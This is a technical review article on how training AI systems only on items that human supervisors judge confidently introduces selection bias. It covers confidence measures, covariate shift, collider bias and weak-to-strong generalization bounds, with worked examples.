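# Selection bias from training AI only on cases human supervisors judge confidently

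## Why supervisors' confidence is used to choose training data

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from human judgements. People label items, for example by marking an answer right or wrong or by picking the better of two replies. Training then adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels, in the hope that it will treat new items the same way. This depends on people being able to tell good from bad, and for some tasks they mostly cannot. One response is to train only on the items that people feel sure about. This removes many wrong labels, but the items that are kept may be unlike the rest. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the kept items and the full pool that changes what the system learns, or what a test of the system measures.

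*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the tasks where the problem is worst. On these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", nobody can write down clear criteria for a good result, and human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People cannot state a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, for example, but they recognise buses very well. But when the task is to decide what a body of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system, an expert's approval is poor evidence that the conclusion is correct. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train a system for such work. Developers can improve the human judgements, for instance by breaking a task into parts that people can check. Or they can train on related work that is easier to supervise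 and rely on the learning to carry over. Training on confident cases is an example of the second approach.

In this setting, a weak supervisor labels the data that a strong student learns from. The student is more capable than the supervisor, or has the potential to be. The supervisor may be a person or another AI model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced this pairing, using a weaker model to label data for a stronger one as an analogy for people supervising systems that surpass them.

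A confidence filter keeps an item for training only if the supervisors' confidence in its label passes a threshold. The items it keeps are the confident subset, and their share of all items is the filter's coverage. The items it drops are the excluded cases. The student never trains on excluded cases but may still encounter them in use, and they will make up most of what it encounters on a task that people mostly cannot judge.

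### A worked example

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 answers as right or wrong. On 100 of the answers they are 95% accurate, and they can tell which 100 these are. On the other 900 they do no better than a coin. They will then label about 95 of the clear answers and 450 of the unclear ones correctly, which gives an average accuracy of

(100 × 0.95 + 900 × 0.50) / 1,000 = 54.5%.

If a developer trains the student on every case, about 455 of the labels are wrong. Keeping only the clear answers reduces that to about five, but leaves 10% of the cases.

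Developers can select training data by confidence without finding better reviewers or knowing the right answers. They need only some sign of how sure the reviewers are. Discarding the unsure labels also seems to lose nothing, since a guess carries no information about the right answer. Keeping them may even do harm if the reviewers' errors follow a pattern. For example, if reviewers tend to mark long answers as right, a capable model can learn from their labels to favour length.

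Filtering a weak supervisor's labels can make them much more accurate. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) treats learning from a weak supervisor as mainly a problem of choosing which of its labels to keep. One supervisor in the paper was a small language model that answered 52.6% of questions correctly, averaged over five test sets. Of the labels the filter kept from this model on world knowledge questions, 98% were correct. The filter was a separate network trained on questions with known answers to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether a label was right. It did not use the model's own statements of how sure it was.

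The 95% figure in the worked example depends on people knowing which 100 answers they can judge. Small lapses can greatly reduce accuracy because the unclear answers outnumber the clear ones nine to one. If the reviewers also feel sure about 100 of the unclear answers, the confident subset grows to 200 items, of which about 145 are labeled correctly, and its accuracy falls to 72.5%. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which annotators (the people who supply labels) gave mostly reliable confidence scores. It also cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overestimate their skill, which would do the most harm on the tasks where people need a filter.

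This approach also assumes that the 100 clear answers teach the student how to handle the other 900. That might not happen even if the labels are clean, because the clear answers might all concern elementary topics or share a surface cue, an easily seen feature such as polish that tends to accompany the correct label without determining it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) presents a training method that depends on learning carrying over from easy problems to hard ones. People supervise a verifier on easy problems, where they are reliable, and the verifier then supervises another model on hard problems.

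That hope is hard to test. To score a student on hard items, a researcher needs correct labels for them, and if people could supply such labels, the items would not be hard in the relevant sense. Experiments therefore have to use stand-ins for the excluded cases that matter most. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) acknowledges this limit on its own experiments, which use only questions that people have labelled reliably. Its results may therefore not extend to questions, such as open scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort produces a dependable label.

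### Four ways of obtaining confidence

A filter needs some measure of confidence to compare with its threshold. Developers get one in four ways, and these measure different things.

The most direct way to measure confidence is to ask annotators to rate how sure they are of each label they give. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) asked six annotators to compare pairs of transcripts in which an AI agent served a customer, and to mark each choice as 0 for a guess, 1 for leaning or 2 for certain. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings let the developer choose the confidence threshold afterwards and see how coverage changes with it. However, two annotators who are equally sure may give different ratings.

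An "unsure" or skip option reduces the confidence rating to two levels, sure enough to label or not, and the annotator chooses between them while labelling. This takes little time, but each annotator sets their own threshold, which the developer can neither inspect nor change later. Annotators can also choose some options that look like skips without being unsure. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons between AI replies, annotators could answer that neither reply was valid, and a single such answer removed the item. An annotator who chose that option may have been certain that both replies were bad.

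Agreement is the share of annotators who chose the majority label. It requires no self-assessment, so an annotator's overconfidence cannot distort it directly, but it requires several labels for each item, and people can agree by chance. In the worked example, three reviewers who guess independently on a right-or-wrong question will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Keeping only answers on which all three agree would retain about 225 of the 900 unclear answers and about 86 of the clear ones, and only 64% of the resulting labels would be correct. With five reviewers, that share rises to about 79%. These figures assume that the reviewers err independently. If they share a mistaken habit, they will agree more often on the unclear answers, and adding reviewers with the same habit will not fix the problem.

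Annotators who compare two items can say whether one is much better or only slightly better. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how developers collect and use human feedback, reports that in 2022 Anthropic kept only comparisons where the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest the scale allowed. Strength of preference is an imperfect stand-in for confidence, since a person can be certain that one reply is slightly better. It is also noisy. *ResponseRank* (2025) used the "clear" and "slight" labels in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, to train reward models, which learn to score replies as people would. On one benchmark, this improved on standard training by 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the paper attributes the small gain partly to noise in the self-reported labels. Annotators' response times, which might have revealed hesitation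 without self-reports, were not a useful substitute.

Different groups of annotators may also use the same strength scale differently. In Wang and colleagues' data, scores for general, scientific and coding tasks cluster around "better", while scores for multilingual tasks cluster around a tie. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its annotators to judge more boldly than the other did, though easier prompts could also explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a rule that drops near-ties removes a larger share of the multilingual items.

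Confidence and agreement tend to rise together, but confidence is a poor guide to whether people agree on any single item. Riedler and colleagues asked five people to read a sentence and decide whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Mean confidence was 5.39 out of 6 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 where they split three to two, so a threshold of 4 would let most of those disputed items through. In *Emotion Ratings* (2021), a study of labelling emotion in sentences, agreement was highest among the most confident answers, but it still scored only .39, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the study by Chang and colleagues, two annotators who had both declared themselves certain chose the same transcript between 68% and 85% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

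Strong preferences can also conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other. A filter applied to each annotator's strength of preference separately would keep both sets of judgements, so the student would train on firm labels that contradict each other.

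A group can also agree when its members are in doubt. Chang and colleagues recorded unanimous choices on 77 of their 150 pairs, but all three annotators were certain on only 41. At least 36 of the unanimous pairs therefore had an annotator who was leaning or guessing. If all the annotators only lean, but lean the same way, an agreement filter keeps an item that a filter on stated confidence ratings would drop.

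In practice developers combine these measures. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per item and kept the three that agreed most closely in strength. They dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points, and they left items whose average rounded to a tie out of reward-model training. In a dataset built this way, a "confident" item is one that passed all of these steps.

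### What a filter changes

Whichever measure it uses, a confidence filter reduces the number of items, changes the mix of items, and usually leaves cleaner labels. All three changes affect a student trained on the confident subset, so researchers cannot tell from its score alone which of them mattered.

Chang and colleagues report figures that show all three, although they filtered with AI judges instead of human confidence. They instructed the agent to behave better in one transcript of each pair than in the other, which gave each pair a provisional label. Two AI judges then compared the transcripts, and a pair was kept only if both judges agreed with the label. This reduced 150 pairs to 104 and raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. The sample started with 50 pairs on each of three criteria, and the filter kept 42 on friendliness and 36 on whether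 the agent solved the problem, but only 26 on clarity.

Part of that gain in accuracy comes from the change in the mix of criteria. Before filtering, 90% of friendliness labels were accurate, compared with 62% of clarity labels, so a larger share of friendliness pairs raises overall accuracy even if no individual label improves. If the judges had dropped as many pairs from each criterion as they did, but at random, accuracy would have risen to about 75.4%. The change in mix therefore accounts for roughly two of the eleven points gained, and the removal of bad labels within each criterion accounts for the rest. A student trained on the 104 pairs would get better labels overall but proportionally less practice at judging clarity, the criterion with the least accurate provisional labels.

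The number of items left after filtering can also make results misleading. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) dropped the pairs of replies whose scores on an automatic checklist were closest. The choice between two filtering rules made almost no difference when the filter removed 20% or 40% of the pairs, but performance fell sharply under both rules when it removed 90%. The paper takes this as a sign that the harder, closer pairs are worth keeping. That may well be right, but a model that loses nine-tenths of its data might do badly whichever pairs remain.

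Researchers usually separate these explanations with a size-matched control, a random training subset of the same size as the filtered one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, for example, train one student on labels their filter chose and another on an equal number drawn at random from the same weak supervisor. This controls for the number of items, but the two subsets still differ in both label quality and the mix of items. Researchers who have correct labels for every item can use them in both subsets, so that only the mix differs. A developer whose supervisors cannot judge the task has no such labels and must rely on experiments from tasks where correct labels are available.

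In the worked example, the choice is between training on all 1,000 labels, which are 54.5% accurate, and training on only the 100 confident ones, which are 95% accurate. Nine-tenths of the answers the student handles in use will be like the 900 left out. Evidence is needed on whether a student trained only on the confident subset does better on such answers than one trained on the whole pool, errors included, and on when the change in the mix of cases does more harm than the cleaner labels do good.

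## How selecting on confidence changes what the data teach

A confidence filter changes the mix of cases because people feel sure about some kinds of item more often than others. Let x stand for an item as the student sees it, for example a question together with an answer. Let π(x) be the probability that people are sure enough about x for the filter to keep it. If p(x) is the frequency of x in the full pool, its frequency among the kept items is

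p(x | kept) = p(x) π(x) / E[π(X)].

The denominator is the average of π over the whole pool, which is the filter's coverage. Filtering makes an item more common if people are sure about it more often than average, and rarer if they are sure about it less often.

Suppose that 70% of the answers in a pool are mathematical proofs and 30% are replies to factual questions. People are sure about 10% of the proofs and 90% of the factual replies. A filter that keeps only the answers people are sure about has a coverage of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%, and the share of proofs falls from 70% to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%. If people were sure about the same fraction of each kind, the filter would reduce the amount of data without changing the mix.

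This formula describes only the inputs. Filtering can also change which labels go with a given input. If y is the correct label, then

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) × P(kept | x, y) / P(kept | x).

If the label doesn't affect whether people feel sure about x, the last two terms cancel and the kept items at each x have the same proportions of labels as the pool. Otherwise, the student learns the wrong proportions.

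Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone trained AI systems on human labels. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made some data go missing. For likelihood-based analyses, one condition is that the data are "missing at random", which roughly means that the chance of a value being missing may depend on what the analyst has observed but not on the missing value itself. The other is that the parameters of the missing-data process are distinct from those the analyst wants to estimate. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) complain in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that people have used the phrase inconsistently.

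Economists met the same problem in surveys, because people choose whether to answer them. In 1979, James Heckman proposed a correction that estimates the probability that each observation enters the sample and uses it to adjust the model. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, points out that Heckman's procedure works only for linear regression, and extends the analysis to classifiers. She studies the case where whole examples are missing, as they are after a confidence filter.

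### When selection depends only on the input

Covariate shift means that the mix of inputs changes while the correct label for each input stays the same. Suppose reviewers check software patches for bugs and feel sure about most short patches but few long ones. If the student is trained only on the patches they feel sure about, its training data will contain too many short ones. The reviewers' doubt does not change whether a patch has a bug, though, and if their confident judgments are right, every patch in the training data is labeled correctly.

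This kind of filter can be harmless. Suppose the student predicts a probability for each label and training looks for the rule with the best average log-likelihood, a score that rewards putting high probability on the labels that occur. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument that the true rule wins whatever the mix of inputs. Write p\* for the true probabilities and q for those of any other rule. At a given input x, the expected advantage of the true rule is

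E[log p\*(Y | x)] − E[log q(Y | x)] = KL(p\* ‖ q) ≥ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions that is never negative. Since the true rule is at least as good at every x, it is at least as good on any average over x, including the average over the confident subset.

Tian credits the first analysis of this effect to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose 2000 paper dealt with very large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the result to limited data. They prove that when the model can represent the true rule, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Its error on the cases met in use shrinks roughly in proportion to

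Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training items, and I_S and I_T measure how much information the training items and the cases met in use carry about the rule's parameters. If the filter keeps few of the items that reveal some part of the rule, the student needs more data to learn that part, but it still learns the right rule in the end.

Zadrozny shows this in a simulation. She drew 1,000 points between −10 and 10 and labelled them at random, using a logistic (S-shaped) curve to set the probability of one label at each value. She then selected points at random, with higher points more likely to be selected. Few low points remained, but the curve fitted to the selected points was the same as the curve fitted to all of them.

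The outcome is different if the model cannot represent the true rule. Suppose that in the pool of proofs and factual replies, the correct factual replies are the long ones and the correct proofs are the short ones. A model that can use both topic and length can learn this pattern from either the full pool or the confident subset. A model that can use only length has to apply one rule to both topics. Trained on the full pool, it will prefer short answers and be right on 70% of the pool. Trained on the confident subset, where 79% of items are factual replies, it will prefer long answers and be right on only 30% of the pool, even though every label in this example is correct.

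Zadrozny found differences of this kind between learning methods on a standard dataset of census records. She made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people and tested on the full population. The gap between biased and unbiased training narrowed for logistic regression as the training sets grew. It did not narrow for a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between the classes while tolerating some errors. Naive Bayes, which assumes features are independent within each class, got worse as the biased training set grew. A decision tree did well, although Zadrozny's analysis had predicted the bias would harm it.

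Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to satisfy the condition approximately. This is plausible as a claim about what such models can represent, but their upper bound on the error also assumes that the training data have a single best fit. A large model may be able to represent both the true rule and a shortcut. If both fit the kept items equally well, the result does not predict which one the model will learn.

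### When selection depends on the label

Selection is label-dependent when, among items with identical inputs, the chance of keeping an item still depends on its label or on information the model does not see. Reviewers who check long arguments may select this way, because they can be sure an argument is wrong after finding one error but must check every step to be sure it is right.

Suppose 60 of 100 arguments that look alike to the student are right. Reviewers are sure about 20% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so the filter keeps 12 right arguments and 32 wrong ones. All 44 labels are correct, but only 27% of the kept arguments are right, compared with 60% in the pool. The student will learn to reject a kind of argument that is usually right. Collecting more data the same way will only reinforce the 27% estimate.

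Hidden information has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers can run a program while the student sees only its code, and the reviewers feel sure mainly when the program crashes. Among programs whose code looks equally promising to the student, the filter will mostly keep those that crashed. In Zadrozny's medical example, doctors choose which patients receive a treatment, so a model that predicts side effects from data on treated patients needs the information the doctors used to choose. She concludes that if selection depends on the input and the label together, and nobody has recorded the variables that control it, there is no hope of learning the correct relation between inputs and labels from the selected sample.

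Selection that depends on the label does less damage if the student can work out the label from the input. If the text of an argument determines whether it is right, and the student can follow it well enough to tell, then arguments with different labels are different inputs to the student. The selection then depends only on the input, so the student can still learn the true rule. A filter that is harmless for one student can therefore harm another that extracts less from the text.

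### When some kinds of item never pass the filter

Overlap requires that every kind of item met in use has some chance of being kept, meaning π(x) is always above zero. Both Zadrozny's analysis and the formula at the start of this section show why this matters. If π(x) is zero, x never appears in training, however large the pool.

Suppose a system has to judge research plans in a field so new that no reviewer ever feels sure about one. Selecting on confidence would remove every such plan from the training data. If reviewers felt sure about one plan in a hundred, 10,000 plans would yield about 100 training examples, and the system would learn about these plans slowly, with a larger pool yielding more examples. When reviewers are never sure, the training data and these plans don't overlap, so the system can only apply what it learned from other cases, which the next section discusses.

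Overlap also depends on how consistently reviewers rate their confidence. If they always gave the same item the same rating, π(x) would be 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the filter would always remove items below it. Some overlap exists only because ratings vary between reviewers and from day to day. In the earlier example with 100 clear answers and 900 unclear ones, a filter that always drops the unclear ones has no overlap on 90% of the pool.

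*Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for learning from yes-or-no labels that annotators get wrong at rates that vary from item to item, up to some limit. It calls an example "distilled" if its label matches the decision of the best possible classifier. The paper proves that a student can learn this classifier from distilled examples alone, provided they cover the same inputs as the full pool.

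To find distilled examples, the method estimates how likely annotators are to label each item "yes" and drops items whose probability falls between two thresholds. Suppose annotators get at most 40% of items wrong in either direction. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct for an item, annotators will say "yes" at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. So if the probability is above 70%, "yes" must be more likely to be correct, and by the same reasoning, if it is below 30%, "no" must be.

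The filter leaves no overlap in that middle band, which breaks the condition the proof relies on. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on these examples alone will not reliably reach the best classifier, even with unlimited data. They therefore add a few correctly labeled items chosen at random from the band, then weight the training items so that their mix resembles the pool's. The filter also changes the labels, since a distilled example always gets the more likely label even where the correct answer varies, but this does not change the best yes-or-no decision.

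They tested the method with simulated label errors on two real datasets, one of handwritten sixes and eights and one of image features. The table gives average accuracy over 1,000 trials for the mildest and most severe error settings. Training on fully correct labels gave 98.1% on the digits and 83.1% on the image features.

| Dataset | Maximum error rates for the two classes | All noisy labels | Confident subset | Confident subset, 20 correct labels from the dropped band, and weighting |
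|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10% and 30% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Digits | 50% and 50% | 77.7% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Image features | 10% and 30% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 82.1% |
| Image features | 50% and 50% | 68.7% | 64.5% | 75.6% |

The filter alone helped on the digits at all seven error settings, but on the image features it helped slightly at three and did harm at four, with the most harm when the labels were worst. These results assume the developer knows the maximum error rates. When the method had to estimate those rates from the noisy labels, the filter alone still helped on the digits but did worse than training on everything at all seven settings on the image features.

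Cheng and colleagues did not use a size-matched control, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from having less data. But 20 extra labels, which barely change the size of the training set, raised accuracy from 64.5% to 75.6% when combined with the weighting. Adding the same labels to the full noisy set raised accuracy by only about half a point. This suggests the missing band accounts for much of the loss, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the new labels from that of the weighting.

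*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) notes the same trade-off, that selecting for cleaner labels shifts the mix of training examples. *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Dynamic Distribution Calibration* (2022) calls the training data from regions identified as clean "relatively monotonous" and adds artificial variation to compensate.

### How a filter can make polish look like correctness

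A filter can also mislead a student when every kind of item has some chance of passing. Suppose correctness and polish are independent in a set of 1,000 answers, with 250 in each of the four combinations. People confidently judge 90% of the answers whose polish matches their correctness, but only 10% of those where the two conflict, such as a sloppy answer that seems right, because they hesitate over them.

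| Kind of answer | In the pool | Kept | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Unpolished and wrong | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Polished and wrong | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Unpolished and correct | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The filter keeps 450 matching answers and 50 conflicting ones. Half the polished answers in the pool are correct, compared with 90% of those it keeps. Suppose a model judges by polish alone, calling every polished answer right and every unpolished answer wrong. It will score 90% if the developer tests it on a held-out sample of the kept answers, but 50% on the full pool and 10% on the excluded cases.

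Simple checks will not reveal the problem, because half the kept answers are correct and half are polished, as in the pool. Only the relation between correctness and polish has changed. To detect this, a developer would have to think of polish as a possible cue and know the correct labels of some excluded cases.

The misleading test score is a separate problem from the training. Zadrozny notes that even a model unaffected by selection gets a biased score on selected items, because the score is an average over the items in the test. She therefore considers it more important to correct the evaluation than the training. When she sampled records of charity donations and made richer donors three times as likely to be included, the average donation in the sample was consistently higher than the true average.

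### Why the correlation appears

Polish and correctness are unrelated among the 1,000 answers. They become correlated after filtering because both affect people's confidence, and the filter selects on confidence. Statisticians call a variable that two others influence a collider, and the correlation that comes from selecting on it collider bias or Berkson's bias. Joseph Berkson described it in hospital patients, among whom two unrelated illnesses can appear connected because either one can put a person in hospital.

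The pattern of confidence determines how strong the correlation is and which way it runs. For two features that are independent in the pool, the odds ratio among the kept items is

(π₁₁ × π₀₀) / (π₁₀ × π₀₁),

where π₁₁ is the chance of keeping an answer that is both polished and correct, π₀₀ one that is neither, and the other two are the chances for the conflicting answers. A ratio of 1 means no association. In this example it is (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.1) = 81. The odds that a kept answer is correct are 9 to 1 if it is polished and 1 to 9 if it is not.

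The filter teaches the student to treat polish as a sign of correctness when people are surest about polished correct answers and unpolished wrong ones. A general preference for polish would not have this effect. If people were sure about 80% of polished answers and 40% of unpolished ones, regardless of correctness, the ratio would be 1 and polish would remain uninformative. If they were sure about everything except unpolished wrong answers, all the kept unpolished answers would be correct but only half the polished ones would be, so polish would look like a sign of error.

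The selection is label-dependent for a student that can detect only polish, because a polished answer's chance of being kept depends on whether it is correct. If the student can recognise correctness from the text, the selection depends only on the input, and all four combinations of polish and correctness have some chance of passing. With correct labels, the true rule fits all 500 kept answers and the polish rule fits 450, so the student has 50 answers from which to learn that polish is the wrong guide, compared with 500 in the full pool.

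### When people are sure and wrong

Those 50 answers are also the ones on which polish is most likely to mislead people. Suppose that on half of them, polish leads people to give the wrong label confidently. The true rule then fits 475 of the 500 labels, made up of the 450 matching answers and 25 of the conflicting ones. The polish rule also fits 475, made up of the same 450 and the other 25, so the labels can't show which rule people meant to teach. Collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the conflicting answers would still split evenly between the two rules. The student will probably learn whichever rule is easier for it to learn.

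The labels on the confident subset are 95% accurate, as in the earlier worked example. A developer who measured only label accuracy would have no reason to worry.

Whether the filter is worse than training on everything depends on the labels it removes. Only conflicting answers can distinguish the two rules, because both rules make the same prediction on matching answers. If people guess at random on the 450 excluded conflicts, those labels also divide evenly, and the full pool is no more useful than the confident subset. If people are right on 60% of them, 270 labels match the true rule and 180 match the polish rule, so the filter removes the only evidence that could have broken the tie correctly. If polish sways people so much that they are right on only 40%, 270 labels match the polish rule and 180 match the true rule, so removing them helps.

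The results of a more general analysis are also mixed. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a weak supervisor that labels data for a strong student when a misleading cue goes with the label in most cases. Their term for the cases where the cue fails is the "minority group". In the polish example, the conflicting answers are the minority group, and the filter reduces their share from 50% to 10%. In the paper's mathematical model, the student's advantage over its supervisor tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the minority share in the supervisor's training data and the minority share in the student's. If the difference is large enough, the advantage can disappear even if the student has unlimited data.

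A filter that removes minority cases should therefore do harm when the supervisor learned from balanced data, but it can help when the supervisor saw few such cases. Liu and colleagues tested the second situation on four image datasets. They trained a student on a balanced set labelled by a supervisor that had seen few or no minority cases, then retrained it on the items the student was most confident about. This selection removed a disproportionate share of the minority group. Compared with retraining on every item, it raised average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and on the three datasets with a clearly defined worst-served group, it raised that group's accuracy by 3.7 to 8.6 points. However, the student had already trained once on all the items, whereas a filter on the supervisors' confidence would have kept it from ever seeing the excluded cases.

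## Theoretical results on whether learning carries over to the excluded cases

A student may judge a type of case correctly even if the filter excludes every example of it, provided the student treats those cases like the ones it trained on. This depends on how closely the excluded cases resemble the kept ones, and on which rule the student learns when several fit the training data.

### When excluded cases resemble kept ones

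In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove a bound on the student's error in cases that its supervisor declined to label. Their weak supervisor labels some inputs, which correspond to the confident subset, and abstains on the rest, which correspond to the excluded cases. Because the two sets share no items, a developer cannot make up for the excluded cases by giving some training items more weight. The bound holds whatever share of inputs the supervisor labels. An earlier bound by Wei and colleagues, adapted to this setting, would require the supervisor to label at least two-thirds of them.

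The proof relies on the idea of neighbours, inputs that differ only slightly, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. Write N(x) for the neighbours of x and f for the student. The first condition is robustness, meaning that the student gives an input the same label as its neighbours. The chance that it fails to do so at x is

r(f, x) = P(f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x)),

and in the simplest version of the theorem the student is robust at x if this is zero.

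The other condition, expansion, is that groups of excluded cases have enough neighbours among the kept ones. For every group U that makes up more than a share q of the excluded cases,

P(N(U) | S) > c × P(U | T).

A larger c means the two sets are better connected, and q sets the size below which a group may be isolated. Lang and colleagues apply the condition separately to the items with each correct label. It has to hold only for particular groups, such as the excluded cases on which some possible student would be robust but wrong.

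Suppose four kept arguments and four excluded ones are all valid, with these links between neighbours:

| Excluded argument | Neighbours among the kept arguments |
|---|---|
| E1 | K1, K2 |
| E2 | K2, K3 |
| E3 | K3, K4 |
| E4 | K4, K1 |

If the student wrongly rejects E1 and is robust there, it must also reject K1 and K2. These two are half of the kept arguments, and training penalises both mistakes. Any two excluded arguments have at least three kept neighbours between them, and any three have all four kept arguments as neighbours. The condition therefore holds for every group and any c below 1. A robust student that gets all the kept arguments right must also get the excluded ones right.

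The same reasoning works for larger sets. If the labels on the kept items are correct, then

error on T ≤ (share of T where the student is not robust) + max(q, error on S / c).

If E4 lost its two links, training would not penalize the student for rejecting it. The condition would then hold only if q were at least a quarter, and the bound would allow errors on a quarter of the excluded arguments. Similarly, if a filter drops a whole topic that has no neighbours among the kept items, the theorem gives no guarantee for that topic.

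The full theorem allows for wrong labels. If α is the share of kept items with a given correct label that the supervisor gets wrong, and e is the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, the bound is

error on T ≤ (1 + α / (1 − 2α)) × (share of T where the student is not robust) + max(q, (e − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

The formula subtracts cα from the student's disagreement with the labels because a good student should disagree with the wrong ones. To justify this, Lang and colleagues also assume that the excluded cases the student gets right have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled kept items. The supervisor must be right on more than half of the kept items in each class, and the student must fit the labels reasonably well. A further version requires only that the student give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, but the excluded cases must then stay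 well connected to the kept ones even after a small share of the links is removed.

The guarantee can fail if people's confidence depends on a surface cue. In an example from the paper, a supervisor marks film reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and abstains on the others. A student that judges reviews by their individual words can fit every label using those two words alone, so it can only guess on the excluded reviews. This student isn't robust, because paraphrasing an excluded review to include "incredible" can change how the student classifies it.

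A stricter version of the earlier polish example has the same problem. Suppose people are sure only about polished correct answers and unpolished wrong ones, so every excluded correct answer is unpolished. If neighbours must be equally polished, the excluded correct answers have no neighbours among the kept correct answers, and expansion fails. If a polished rewrite counts as a neighbour, they do have such neighbours, but a student that judges by polish changes its prediction after the rewrite, so robustness fails. The theorem's guarantee applies to a student that already ignores polish, but the theorem does not show that training will produce one.

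Lang and colleagues tested their conditions on IMDb film reviews, using the two-word supervisor. The student was a simple classifier that took its inputs from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. Paraphrases written by language models served as neighbours. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| Correct label | Supervisor's error on kept reviews | Student's error on kept reviews | Student's error on excluded reviews | Bound for excluded reviews |
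|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% | 37% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% | 33% |

The student did much better than chance on reviews of a kind it had never trained on, although its error on negative reviews was four times as high as on the kept ones. However, the supervisor had excluded these reviews because they lacked two particular words, which has little to do with how hard they are to judge. A filter based on human confidence would exclude harder cases, which may have fewer neighbours among the kept ones.

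The bounds also depend on a search for the worst-connected group, but the search was approximate and could have missed a worse one. Because the search is for groups that the student gets wrong, it requires correct labels for the excluded cases. A developer whose supervisors cannot judge those cases cannot directly check whether the theorem applies.

### When labelled examples come from an easier problem

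For some problems, any fast method of producing correctly labelled examples must leave out hard ones. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves this for NP-hard problems, assuming that NP ≠ coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, some "no" answers to an NP-hard problem have no short proof.

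Suppose a fast program turns random bits into instances of an NP-hard problem, each with its correct answer, and can produce every instance. The random bits that produce an instance whose answer is "no" would then be a short proof of that answer, since anyone could rerun the program and check. Every "no" would have a short proof, which contradicts the assumption that some do not. The program must therefore miss some instances. Those it can produce form a sub-problem in which both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs, and computer scientists believe such problems are easier than NP-hard ones.

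The paper's experiment used conjunctive query containment, the task of deciding whether the results of one database query of a simple form include the results of another on every possible database. Yehuda and colleagues sampled query pairs from the "phase transition", the region between one where most pairs are contained and one where most are not. They labelled the pairs with Vampire, an automated theorem prover, then generated many more by changing them in ways that preserve the label. They trained a neural network on millions of the resulting examples.

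The network scored 94.2% on "aug", a test set made with the same kind of augmentation. It scored 80.4% on "all-cqc" and 64.7% on "μ(10, 8)", two test sets that did not rely on augmentation. The 80.4% is a weak result, because a program that always answered "not contained" would score above 90% on all-cqc. The test sets differ in difficulty and in their balance of answers, so the gaps between the scores do not measure the effect of augmentation alone. Still, a developer who looked only at the aug score would have badly overestimated the network, just as a developer who tested a student only on confident cases would overestimate the student.

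Human labellers resemble the generator in that they have limited time and can often give a short reason for an answer when they are sure of it and right. A filter that keeps only such answers selects problems that people can solve with limited effort. These form an easier sub-problem almost by definition, without any complexity assumption.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. The theorem concerns problems whose size can grow without limit, but judging a research plan has no obvious equivalent of size. People can also get labels from outside their own reasoning, for example by running an experiment or waiting for an outcome. The theorem also does not establish what share of instances the generator misses, and that share might be small.

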